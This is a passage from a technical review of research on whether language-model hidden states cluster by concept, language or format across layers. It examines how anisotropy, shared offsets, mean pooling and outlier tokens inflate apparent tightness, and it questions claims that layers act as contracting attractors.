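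A boundary between two groups also doesn't show that either is tightly clustered, because two wide clouds of points can lie on either side of it with almost no gap between them. It is therefore weaker evidence of clustering than small distances within groups and large distances between them. Saglam and colleagues sampled 12 layers per model (8 in the smallest), working back from the last, so they could have missed a peak at an earlier layer in the deeper models.

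### The trajectory study deserves little weight

Pandey and colleagues make a claim closer to Chytas and Singh's. They followed prompts through the layers of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and describe related prompts as converging into "attractor basins". They tested this with 30 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions. They scaled the hidden states to length 1 and measured separation with their convergence index. The index was near zero in the early layers, rose from about the middle of each network and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With shuffled category labels, the peaks were 0.02 or 0.03.

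Shuffling the labels shows that the groupings aren't arbitrary, but prompts about animals would also pass this test if they merely shared a sentence pattern. As a second control, Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the layers. This can move the peak along the curve but can't lower it, because the index at each layer depends only on that layer's hidden states.

As a third control, Pandey and colleagues ran the prompts through untrained copies of the models, with random weights. They state in the abstract that all the effects vanish in these networks. They report the curvature of the path through the layers and the similarity between neighbouring layers for them, but not the convergence index, so we don't know how much of the index comes from training.

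The numbers are also in doubt because the caption of a figure on ambiguous words, such as "bank", refers to a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data". In the caption, the distance between the two meanings grows from 0.103 to 0.666, close to the growth from 0.11 to 0.67 that the text reports for GPT-2. The caption may be left over from a test of the plotting code, but the near match makes it hard to tell which numbers came from a model.

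The convergence index for GPT-2 is puzzling too. For vectors of length 1, an index of 0.41 requires an average distance between categories of at least 0.41, and therefore an average cosine of about 0.92 or lower. But the work on anisotropy found a cosine of 0.996 for random sentences in GPT-2, which would limit the index to about 0.09. The two studies may have used different layers or ways of reading the text, but the difference is large. Until someone reruns the code that Pandey and colleagues published, the work on translations is better evidence for middle-layer clustering.

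### Texts also cluster by grammar and format

Two sentences can have similar hidden states without having similar meanings. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On a neighbourhood measure that runs from 0 for unrelated sets to 1, these pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 when the tokens were kept in order, and above 0.4 when they were averaged. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer.

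In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared the effects of content and format on activations. They wrote 18 kinds of reasoning problem in six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps), with three examples of each combination, for a total of 324 texts. For every pair of texts, they correlated the distance between the last-token states with whether the texts shared a concept or a form. Across five models, the correlation with form was 0.43 to 0.53, while the correlation with concept peaked at 0.10 to 0.20.

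These figures exaggerate the difference, because the two correlations have different maximums. Only 2,754 of the 52,326 pairs share a concept, so even perfect grouping by concept would give a correlation of about 0.39. For form, which 8,586 pairs share, the maximum is about 0.64. The correlation for concept reached between a quarter and a half of its maximum, and the correlation for form between two-thirds and four-fifths. Form still has the larger effect, but the effect of concept is substantial. Yuan and Su also found ten directions in which the texts grouped by concept, with almost no effect of form. They report that these directions also work for concepts not used to find them.

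A shared format can even put different concepts in one cluster. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads (parallel units within each layer) that matter most for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, computed function vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from prompts containing five worked examples. With open-ended questions, the vectors for opposites grouped together across English and French. With multiple-choice questions, the vectors for opposites and for naming a word's category formed a single group.

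This makes sense because a multiple-choice question already contains the answer and asks for a letter, while an open-ended question asks for a new word. Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs grouped by concept, and summed the outputs of the best three. The resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same concept. Some of this similarity comes from choosing heads that grouped by concept. However, adding the vectors during generation also influenced the model's answers, and they transferred between formats better than function vectors did. The method failed for "previous" and "next", where they found no heads that represented the concept consistently.

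### Context moves each concept differently

A concept's region also depends on the sentence around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt and five others, which asked about things like a typical situation or the feelings the word evokes. They subtracted each word's hidden state in the neutral prompt from its state in each of the others to get an arrow showing how that context moved the word. If a context shifted every word in the same way, all the arrows for that context would be identical.

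The arrows were far from identical, but they weren't random. Beyond the average shift, the strongest single direction explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. The reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 for random arrows. So the words share a common shift, which may be part of why steering with a single vector works, but each word also moves in its own way. Words for concrete things varied less in direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved a shorter distance.

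Hu and colleagues also found that these patterns carry over between models. The relations between the arrows in Qwen2.5 7B helped predict the arrows for unseen words in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while shuffled relations gave predictions near chance. The relations between concepts therefore seem more stable than their positions, so an average over prompts of one kind may miss the same concept in prompts of another kind.

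A prompt can also change the relations between concepts. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that stating a rule in the prompt can determine whether the hidden states for a set of concepts form a cycle or a branching tree, even when the rule conflicts with what the model learned in training. The effect was clear only in larger models, which is another reason not to generalise from the three small models that Pandey and colleagues used.

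### Why the studies disagree about depth

The table shows where each grouping was strongest.

| Study | What the texts shared | Where the grouping was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Meaning, across two languages | Middle layers |
| Acevedo and colleagues, translations | Meaning, across seven languages | Central layers |
| Yuan and Su | Type of reasoning, across six forms | 25 to 58 per cent of the way through |
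| Chytas and Singh | Fictional world, language or other subject | Layers 18 to 27 of 32 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Animals, vehicles or emotions | Middle to late layers |
| Saglam and colleagues | Scientific field | Usually the last layers |
| Martins and Dunn | Language | Nearly the same at every layer |
| Acevedo and colleagues, grammar | Sentence structure | High at every layer |

All these studies found that texts with something in common are closer together, or easier to separate from others, than chance would predict. Several also found a stronger effect in larger or more capable models. The studies disagree about which layers show the effect most clearly, but much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of grouping. Meaning that survives a change of language or format is clearest in the middle layers. Features that help the model choose its next word, such as the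 language or the vocabulary of a scientific field, remain strong or grow stronger towards the final layers.

This fits two of Chytas and Singh's results. Their natural-language prompts clustered late, at layer 27. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), using the instruction-tuned version of the same model, found that average vectors for different languages were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. Literature prompts clustered closer to the middle layers, as expected if they shared a subject more than a vocabulary. Prompts about fictional worlds clustered at layers between these two groups. They are harder to classify, since prompts about Narnia share both a subject and a vocabulary.

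Papers disagree about whether the early layers separate languages, but they probably do, because hidden states that early are still close to the vectors for individual words, and different languages mostly use different words. Martins and Dunn found that 99 per cent of Portuguese sentences were nearest the Portuguese centroid at layer 1. *CLaS-Bench* describes the early layers as independent of language, partly because a classifier identified the language with more than 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but that doesn't mean accuracy was low before layer 14.

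## How much of the tightness comes from the way it is measured?

Hidden states can lie very close together even when the texts are unrelated. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case from Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The final summaries of ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. That is a distance of 0.0001, about a hundredth of the distance between the versions of Vasilenko's identity file. Representing each sentence by the average of the same model's token outputs instead lowered the average similarity to 0.453.

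Models that use attention are usually less extreme, but the way researchers measure distances makes texts look closer there too. Most of the causes are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Why a shared vector shrinks every distance

Suppose that every hidden state at some layer is the sum of a vector $m$ that all the states share, called the common offset, and a deviation that varies from text to text. Two texts then have the states $h_1 = m + a$ and $h_2 = m + b$. Cosine distance ignores length, so we can shrink both states to length 1 and call the results $u_1$ and $u_2$. For vectors of length 1,

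$$\|u_1 - u_2\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u_1, u_2)$$

so the cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance between them. If $a$ and $b$ are short compared with $m$, both original states have a length of about $\|m\|$, and $u_1 - u_2$ is about $(a - b)/\|m\|$. The cosine distance $D$ is therefore

$$D \approx \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\|m\|^2}$$

Only the parts of $a$ and $b$ perpendicular to $m$ matter here, because a deviation along $m$ mostly changes the state's length.

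Suppose the offset $m$ has length 10, and two unrelated texts have deviations $a$ and $b$ of length 1, at right angles to $m$ and to each other. Then $\|a-b\|^2$ is 2, and the cosine distance between the two states is about 2/200 = 0.01. Subtracting $m$ from both states leaves $a$ and $b$, whose cosine distance is 1, so it was the offset that made the texts look almost identical.

Now suppose two related texts have deviations with a cosine of 0.5. Their distance is about 0.005 with the offset and 0.5 without it. The offset shrinks the distance by a factor of about 100 for both the related and the unrelated pair, so the unrelated pair is still twice as far apart.

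### How large the shared vector is

The resulting crowding of hidden states into a narrow cone is called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words from every similarity. Uses of one word with an average cosine of 0.95 seem much alike, but they are less alike than random words if random words average 0.99. Wu and colleagues made the same kind of correction for translations. This correction adjusts the zero point but not the scale, so in the example above the related texts would score only 0.005 above the baseline.

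Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, 3 of the 768 coordinates supplied 97 per cent of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate supplied more than 99 per cent. These "rogue dimensions" also largely determined which pairs looked similar. Removing three of them from GPT-2's last layer produced new cosines that explained only 23 per cent of the variation in the old ones. Yet setting these coordinates to zero barely changed which words GPT-2 predicted next. Cosine similarity can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that have little effect on the model's predictions.

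Newer models have the same problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models and found average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states.

The most direct measurements of the shared offset come from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a collection of web text, they averaged the token's hidden states over all its occurrences. They then averaged those 1,000 vectors to estimate the offset. The length of this estimate grew from 35 after GPT-2's first layer to 379 after its last, and from 25 at the input of Gemma 2 2B to 424 after its last layer.

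The training procedure may be part of the cause. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes work that traces a similar offset to Adam, a standard algorithm for updating a model's weights. But that work concerns the vectors a model uses to score possible next words, not its hidden states. In GPT-2, the shared part of the hidden states has a length of only 2.4 at the input, so the layers must add nearly all of it.

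### A distance that falls with depth

Adler and colleagues also measured how far the token averages lie from the shared vector. The last two columns below are estimates from their figures for two unrelated tokens, assuming that the tokens' deviations from the shared vector have the average length and are perpendicular to each other and to that vector.

| GPT-2 layer | Length of shared vector | Average deviation | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
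|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 38 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 62 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 111 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 162 | 0.08 |

The estimate for layer 6 corresponds to a cosine of 0.60, which agrees with Ethayarajh's figure. (The deviations are too long here for the approximation above, so the last column uses $r^2/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the deviation divided by the length of the shared vector.)

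Between the first and last layers, the straight-line distance between tokens more than quadruples while the cosine distance falls by more than three-quarters. The tokens are moving apart, but they would appear to converge on a plot of cosine distance alone, because the vector they share grows faster than their deviations from it. Straight-line distance can mislead in the opposite direction, since hidden states tend to get longer as each layer adds its output.

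Dividing the between-group distance by the within-group distance avoids most of this problem, because a longer offset shrinks both by about the same factor. Subtracting one from the other doesn't avoid it, because the difference shrinks too. With an offset of length 10, the related and unrelated pairs above had distances of 0.005 and 0.01. With an offset of length 3, the distances would be 0.05 and 0.10. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the difference is ten times larger with the shorter offset. Chytas and Singh choose the layer with the largest difference, so their rule favours layers with a small offset, even if the concepts are no better separated there.

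The choice of measure matters for Vasilenko's experiment too. Vasilenko takes a falling within-group distance as a sign of convergence. In Gemma 2 9B, that distance fell at each successive layer tested, but the ratio went from 3.1 to 2.6 and then 2.8. The ratio can also mislead, because if the texts in a group are nearly identical, the within-group distance is close to zero and the ratio is enormous for a trivial reason.

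### Averaging makes long texts look tight

Mean pooling can shrink distances further. Suppose that each token's hidden state is $m + e_t$, where the deviations $e_t$ are independent, average to zero and have an average squared length of $s^2$. The average over $T$ tokens is

$$\bar h = m + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

The squared length of the sum contains $T$ terms of size $s^2$, plus products of different deviations, which average to zero because the deviations are independent. Dividing by $T^2$ leaves $s^2/T$. Two unrelated texts of $T$ tokens therefore have an average squared distance of $2s^2/T$, and the earlier formula gives

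$$D \approx \frac{s^2}{T\,\|m\|^2}$$

If the texts are twice as long, the distance halves, whatever they are about.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a similar formula and confirm the effect on random vectors, without using a language model. With their settings, the formula gives a distance of 0.29 between two random "texts" of 100 tokens and 0.04 between two of 1,000 tokens.

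This can also distort the ratio if the comparison texts have a different length. Suppose the texts under study have 1,600 tokens each and the controls have 400. The within-group distance is proportional to 1/1,600 + 1/1,600, and the between-group distance to 1/1,600 + 1/400, which is 2.5 times as large. The long texts seem to form a cluster even though every token is random.

Tokens in real texts aren't independent, which weakens the effect. If the deviations of two tokens in the same text have an average product of $r s^2$, the squared length of their average is

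$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right) r\right)$$

As the text gets longer, this variance approaches $r s^2$ instead of zero. With $r = 0.01$, going from 100 tokens to 1,000 cuts it by 45 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for independent tokens. The remaining variance comes from what the tokens of one text have in common, such as its subject, style or language. Averaging therefore causes some distortion, but it also removes noise that hides these properties.

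The size of $r$ in practice is hard to determine. Ethayarajh found that, in GPT-2, words in the same sentence were no more similar than random words, which suggests a small $r$, but rogue dimensions could hide a modest correlation. In Vasilenko's experiment, cutting the files to 256 tokens reduced the between-group distance at layer 8 from 0.0260 to 0.0153, although the formula for independent tokens predicts an increase. The distance may have fallen because the files had similar openings.

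Mitra and Kumar also tested four code models on 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The ratio between two solutions' token counts explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variation in how close the Python solution seemed to the others. For translated sentences in Mistral 7B, it explained 23 per cent of the variation in similarity between English and French and 33 per cent between English and German. Part of this effect may come from real differences in content, since a much longer solution or translation often includes something extra.

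They argue that Python looks close to the other languages because its solutions have the fewest tokens. But their formula implies that having fewer tokens should make Python look farther away, because averages over fewer tokens are noisier and so less similar to everything else. The experiment shows that length matters, but it doesn't explain why Python looked central.

### One token can dominate the average

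The first token of a text needs separate treatment. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's hidden state can become hundreds of times larger than those of the other tokens at one particular layer. In Qwen3 4B, it then pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text was.

Suppose that the first token's state has length 300 and is the same in every text, and that the other tokens average to a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token adds a vector of length 3 to the average. Two unrelated texts of this length would then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so their cosine distance would be 0.1 instead of 1.

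The same token can also push similar texts apart. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it contributes only 0.3. Even if the other tokens in the long text have exactly the same average as those in the short one, the distance between the two texts is still 0.42. Comparing a summary with the full document could easily produce a gap like this.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that extreme activation values appear in Gemma 2 2B and 9B only when the input starts with the special token that marks the beginning of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links an extreme first token to an apparent compression of hidden states in the middle layers. Many studies find their tightest clusters in those layers, so leaving the first token out of the average is an easy and useful check.

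### Shared words, format and language

Texts on the same subject usually share words, and a token's hidden state still identifies the word well beyond the first layer. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that in the early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same word. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when the vocabulary was varied.

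If each word's hidden states stay near an average $c_w$, the average for a whole text is roughly

$$\bar h \approx \sum_w p_w c_w$$

where $p_w$ is the fraction of tokens that are word $w$. This is close to a word count. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same vector, and a paraphrase that kept the original's names and technical terms would land near it even if the model had registered little else.

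Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 words with more than one meaning to separate the effect of sharing a word from the effect of sharing a meaning. They compared sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and a riverside, with sentences that used different words for the same thing. In all nine models, sharing the word produced more similar activations than sharing the meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The difference shrank with depth in GPT-2. The activations came from inside the MLP at a single word, so we can't tell from these results how large the effect is for the average of a whole text. But they suggest that translations, which share few words, are a better test of common meaning than paraphrases.

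Two documents could also be close because of shared headings and punctuation rather than their subject. Yuan and Su's reasoning problems grouped more strongly by form than by concept, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Language matters too, since Martins and Dunn found that almost every sentence was nearest the centroid of its own language. If the group under study is in Russian and the controls are in English, much of the distance between them may come from the difference in language.

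### What the corrections fix and what they distort

The simplest correction is to subtract the average hidden state before computing any distance. This removes the offset, but the result depends on which texts supply the average. The tea and bicycle sentences have an overall average of (3.5, 0). Subtracting it barely changes the distance between the two tea sentences, which goes from 0.040 to 0.042, but raises the between-group distance from 1.00 to 1.98. The two subjects now look like opposites. This happens with any two groups of texts, because their overall average lies on the line between their centroids. The average should come from a large, separate collection of ordinary texts, preferably in the same language and format.

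Subtracting the average vector can hide useful differences. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states for 169 demographic groups matched survey data. Subtraction raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study needed to distinguish groups of the same type, so it kept the original vectors.

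Subtracting the average also does little about coordinates that vary widely. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. That correction helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined the cosine. Standardising worked best overall. It subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, so no coordinate can dominate because of its scale.

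However, standardising gives a coordinate containing only faint noise as much weight as one that carries real information. It can also remove differences in the size of the gap between groups. Suppose two groups have the same number of texts, and a coordinate is near $+g$ for every text in one group and near $-g$ for every text in the other. Its standard deviation is about $g$, so after standardising the gap is about 2 whether $g$ was 0.1 or 100. Standardising also needs many texts, because 15 files aren't enough to estimate 4,096 standard deviations well.

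Another method removes the few directions along which the hidden states vary most. In a small study, the main direction may be the difference between the groups, so removing it would remove the cluster. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) makes the more general point that vectors spread perfectly evenly in all directions can't form clusters. Keeping only the main directions can be just as misleading. At some layers of Qwen3 8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions contained 98 per cent of the variation, but a classifier using only those two identified a text's language no better than chance. Using the remaining directions, it was 96 to 99 per cent accurate.

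Matching the lengths of the texts controls for the effect of averaging, but cutting every text to its first 512 tokens means comparing only the openings, which may not represent the rest. In Russian, 512 tokens is only about 190 words, based on the ratio of tokens to words in Vasilenko's identity file. Averaging the hidden states of 512 tokens sampled at random from each complete text would include the later parts, although those states would still depend on the full context.

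Rank-based measures use the order of the distances, not their size. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words with XLSR-53, a speech model whose hidden states are all very similar. Each word appeared in ten recordings. On average, 5.5 of the 10 recordings ranked nearest to a query contained the right word, including the recording the query came from, while a random choice of 10 would include about 0.1. Small differences in distance can therefore be informative even when all the distances are similar. Neighbour rankings can also be robust to the offset. In Holmström and colleagues' study, subtracting the average changed a nearest-neighbour score by only 0.003 on average.

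However, ranking texts by distance can't measure tightness. Some text is always the nearest, even if it is far away, and a related text at distance 0.99 ranks ahead of an unrelated one at 1.00 just as it would at 0.04. Ranking the coordinates inside each vector and comparing those ranks stops a single large coordinate from dominating, but it doesn't remove an offset spread over many coordinates, because the offset then largely determines their order in every text.

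Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the tokens are to one another within each text, without averaging each text first. The method needs matching tokens, so they used only those that appeared in both texts, which favours shared words. Despite the method's name, the formula they give doesn't subtract the average, so a large common offset would push the score towards 1 for any two texts. Their score of 0.9997 for English and French sentences in Mistral 7B may therefore reflect the offset more than shared meaning.

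## Do the layers pull texts towards a fixed region?

Chytas and Singh explain their clusters with a theory about attractors, in which the layers draw nearby hidden states into a region and bring back a state that is pushed a short way out. The distances in the previous sections show only where the states are, and states can be close together without being pulled there. Testing the theory requires pushing a state a short way out of its cluster and checking whether the layers bring it back.

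### What counts as a step

Any claim about attractors needs a state and a rule that leads from one state to the next. For Chytas and Singh, the state is a text's vector and each layer is a step. Other researchers define the steps differently. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats the writing of one token as a step, since each token becomes part of the model's next input. It describes correct and false answers as two basins of attraction, meaning sets of starting states that lead to the same end. Corrupting a single step left the model stuck on the false answer 87.5 per cent of the time.

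Chytas and Singh also cite work on repeated paraphrasing, where each step rewrites the whole text and the outputs end up alternating between two versions. People also use the term "attractor" when two chatbots in a long conversation drift into the same habits, whatever the opening topic.

All of this could be true even if the layers had no attractors. A model that writes text applies the same network repeatedly and feeds its output back in, so it can easily get stuck in a loop. A single pass has no such feedback, and in most language models each layer has its own weights.

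### The theory behind the name

The theory starts with a contraction, a map that brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor. In symbols, a map $f$ is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that

$$d(f(x), f(y)) \le c\, d(x, y)$$

for all points $x$ and $y$. On the number line, $f(x) = x/2 + 3$ is a contraction with $c = 1/2$. Starting from 0 and applying it repeatedly gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on. Starting from 100 gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 6, the only number that the map leaves where it is. Banach proved in 1922 that this always happens: a contraction on a complete space (one without gaps, such as the space of hidden states) has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from any start.

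An iterated function system uses several contractions at once. The Hutchinson operator applies every one of them to a set of points and takes all the results together:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = f_1(S) \cup f_2(S) \cup \dots \cup f_N(S)$$

Applying the two maps $x/3$ and $x/3 + 2/3$ to all the numbers from 0 to 1 gives two intervals, each a third as long as the original, with a gap between them. Applying both maps again gives four shorter intervals, and repeating this approaches a fractal called the Cantor set. Any other bounded starting set leads to the same fractal, which is why mathematicians call it the attractor of the system.

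Chytas and Singh propose that the layers up to the one where a concept's prompts gather act like such a system, with a separate attractor for each concept. They call this hypothesis "meaningful (or at worst, plausible)". They also point to the nested clusters they found for arithmetic, which look a little like a fractal. But any subject with categories and subcategories could produce nested clusters, and theirs have only two or three levels.

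### One affine map per concept

To connect the theory with a real model, Chytas and Singh replace all the layers up to the chosen one with a single map, applied several times:

$$\phi(V) = MV + t$$

The map $\phi(V) = MV + t$ is affine, where $V$ is a hidden state, $M$ is a matrix and $t$ is a vector. For each concept, the researchers look for the $M$, $t$ and number of times to apply $\phi$ that bring the prompts' starting vectors as close as possible to their hidden states at the chosen layer. They require $M$ to shrink every vector, so $\phi$ is a contraction. Its fixed point is $V^* = (I - M)^{-1}t$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

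The attractor of this simplified system is a single point with no inner structure, so the fitted map doesn't predict the nested clusters that suggested a fractal. Chytas and Singh acknowledge that some concepts might need several maps, but they fit only one per concept.

They also appeal to the Collage Theorem. In its textbook form, the theorem bounds the distance from a set $S$ to an attractor without computing the attractor. If one application of the operator moves $S$ by at most $\varepsilon$, then $S$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ of the attractor. For example, the map $x/2 + 3$ moves the point 5.5 to 5.75, a shift of 0.25, so 5.5 is at most 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 from the fixed point. The fixed point is 6, so the actual distance is exactly 0.5.

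Chytas and Singh state the theorem in the other direction. If a concept's cluster is close to the fixed point, one application of $\phi$ will move it only a little. This is also true, because the cluster's shift is at most $(1 + c)$ times its distance from the fixed point. However, it assumes that the cluster is close to the fixed point, which is what one would want to show. In either form, the theorem describes the fitted map and doesn't establish whether the model's layers behave like that map.

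### Why a good fit is weak evidence

If $M$ is zero and $t$ is the centroid of a concept's cluster, $\phi$ sends every input to the centroid in one step. This map is a contraction with $c = 0$, and its error is the average distance from the prompts to their centroid, which is 0.01 for the two tea sentences in the worked example. The best-fitting map must do at least as well as this one, so any tight cluster guarantees a good fit, however the layers produced it.

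The best map also has far more parameters than values to fit. For Llama 3.1 8B, $M$ and $t$ contain about 16.8 million numbers, while seven prompts about Narnia provide 28,672. Chytas and Singh plot fitted points next to real ones for four concepts, but they don't report the fitting error, the number of repetitions, how strongly $M$ contracts or how well the map works on held-out prompts.

Another problem is that each map is fitted after the prompts have been sorted by concept. Banach's theorem applies to every starting point, so the map for tea would send every text to the tea region, including the sentences about bicycles. The real layers don't do this. With four maps for four fictional worlds, someone has to know which world a prompt is about before choosing the map, but the layers are supposed to do that sorting.

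The fit would be much better evidence if it predicted something that wasn't built into it. One check is to fit the map on some prompts about Narnia and see whether it places new ones more accurately than the centroid does. Another is to compare the result after 12 repetitions with the real hidden state after 12 layers. The two should be close if 24 repetitions stand for 24 layers. The trivial map would fail this check unless the cluster had already formed by layer 12.

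### Different layers, each used once

Banach's theorem applies only when the same map is used at every step. When the maps differ, points can still come together without approaching any fixed place. For example, applying $x/2 + 3$ and $x/2 - 3$ alternately to 0 and 100 gives 3 and 53, then −1.5 and 23.5, then 2.25 and 14.75. The gap halves every time, but the numbers approach 2 after the first map and −2 after the second. With 32 different layers, the meeting place could change at every layer. Contraction could then explain why prompts are close together at layer 24 even if there is no fixed region that they approach.

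There may also be too few steps to get close to the fixed point. Starting at distance 1, 24 applications of a contraction with a factor of 0.9 leave a distance of about 0.08, and with a factor of 0.99 they leave 0.79. The result depends on the strength of the contraction, which Chytas and Singh don't report.

A layer also isn't really a map from one text vector to another, because attention moves information between tokens. Two texts could have the same average vector at one layer and different averages at the next. Using the last token's vector instead of the average has a different problem. In Llama 3.1, a token's starting vector depends only on which token it is, so all questions that end with a question mark have the same last-token vector before the first layer. If Chytas and Singh read the last token, those prompts start at a distance of 0 and the layers can only move them apart.

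Real layers don't look like contractions when measured, either. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. This matrix describes how a layer's output responds to a tiny change in its input. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns of change, and for a contraction none of them can be larger than 1 in size. In Llama's middle layers, 17 to 30 per cent were larger than 1, and the share was higher in the early and late layers.

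They also multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a tiny change through the whole network. In Llama, the changes ended up concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo, the figure was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so training causes much of the concentration. The figure measures how unequal the directions are, not whether changes shrink, so it doesn't show that texts are pulled towards an attractor. A map that multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves nine others unchanged shrinks nothing, yet its figure is about 1.01. In trained models, the feature responsible for the concentration also made the overall response several orders of magnitude larger.

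These figures don't rule out contraction among the prompts for one concept, because the directions in which Narnia prompts differ could be among those that shrink. But that would be narrower than the contraction in the theory, which must bring every pair of points closer together.

A state that is settling should also take smaller and smaller steps. With $x/2 + 3$, the steps from 0 are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. *Transformer Dynamics*, an earlier conference abstract by the same pair (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden states moved by roughly the same amount at each early layer, then by more, with the steepest increase in the last third of the network. The cosine similarity between successive states rose with depth, so their direction changed less and less. That alone doesn't show settling, because it also happens when a vector keeps growing and each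 new addition is small by comparison.

Related texts don't always get steadily closer together from layer to layer, even by cosine distance. For example, the versions of Vasilenko's identity file were further apart at layer 16 of Llama than at layer 8.

### Clustering theorems concern the tokens of one text

There are real theorems on attraction in transformers. Geshkovski and colleagues proved several of them from 2023 onwards, and Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, sets them out together. They treat the tokens of a text as particles on the surface of a sphere, all pulling on one another. If $x_i$ is the position of token $i$, it moves according to

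$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\, x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}\right)$$

The fraction is an average of all the tokens, weighted towards those close to token $i$. The number $\beta$ sets how strong this weighting is, and $P_{x_i}$ keeps the token on the sphere. So each token moves towards the tokens it resembles.

In three or more dimensions, all the tokens end up at one point from almost any starting arrangement. But when $\beta$ is large and the tokens begin in well-separated groups, each group first collapses into a tight cluster, in a time proportional to $\beta$. The clusters stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$, and then merge, starting with the closest pair. A real model has a limited number of layers, so we would expect it to stop while several clusters remain.

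These theorems are about a much simplified language model. It has no MLPs and no learned matrices to decide which tokens attend to which, all its layers are identical, and its attention runs in both directions. How fast tokens converge also depends on where the model normalises them. In a simplified case where all pairs of tokens are equally similar, one minus their cosine similarity shrinks exponentially with time $t$ if the model normalises tokens after attention, but only like $1/t^2$ if it normalises them before, as GPT and Llama models do.

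Rigollet illustrates the effect with ALBERT, an older language model in which the similarities between tokens concentrate near 1 by layer 48. Unlike most language models, ALBERT reuses one set of weights at every layer, so it literally applies the same map repeatedly. It therefore isn't good evidence about Llama.

*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) studies a similar model in discrete steps instead of continuous time. The model has a huge number of stable arrangements when there are many tokens and many dimensions. If individual tokens in a cluster are displaced slightly, attention pulls them back together, but a large enough random displacement breaks the cluster into many small ones. If a whole cluster is rotated, it stays in its new position, so tokens in this model are attracted to one another and not to any particular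 place.

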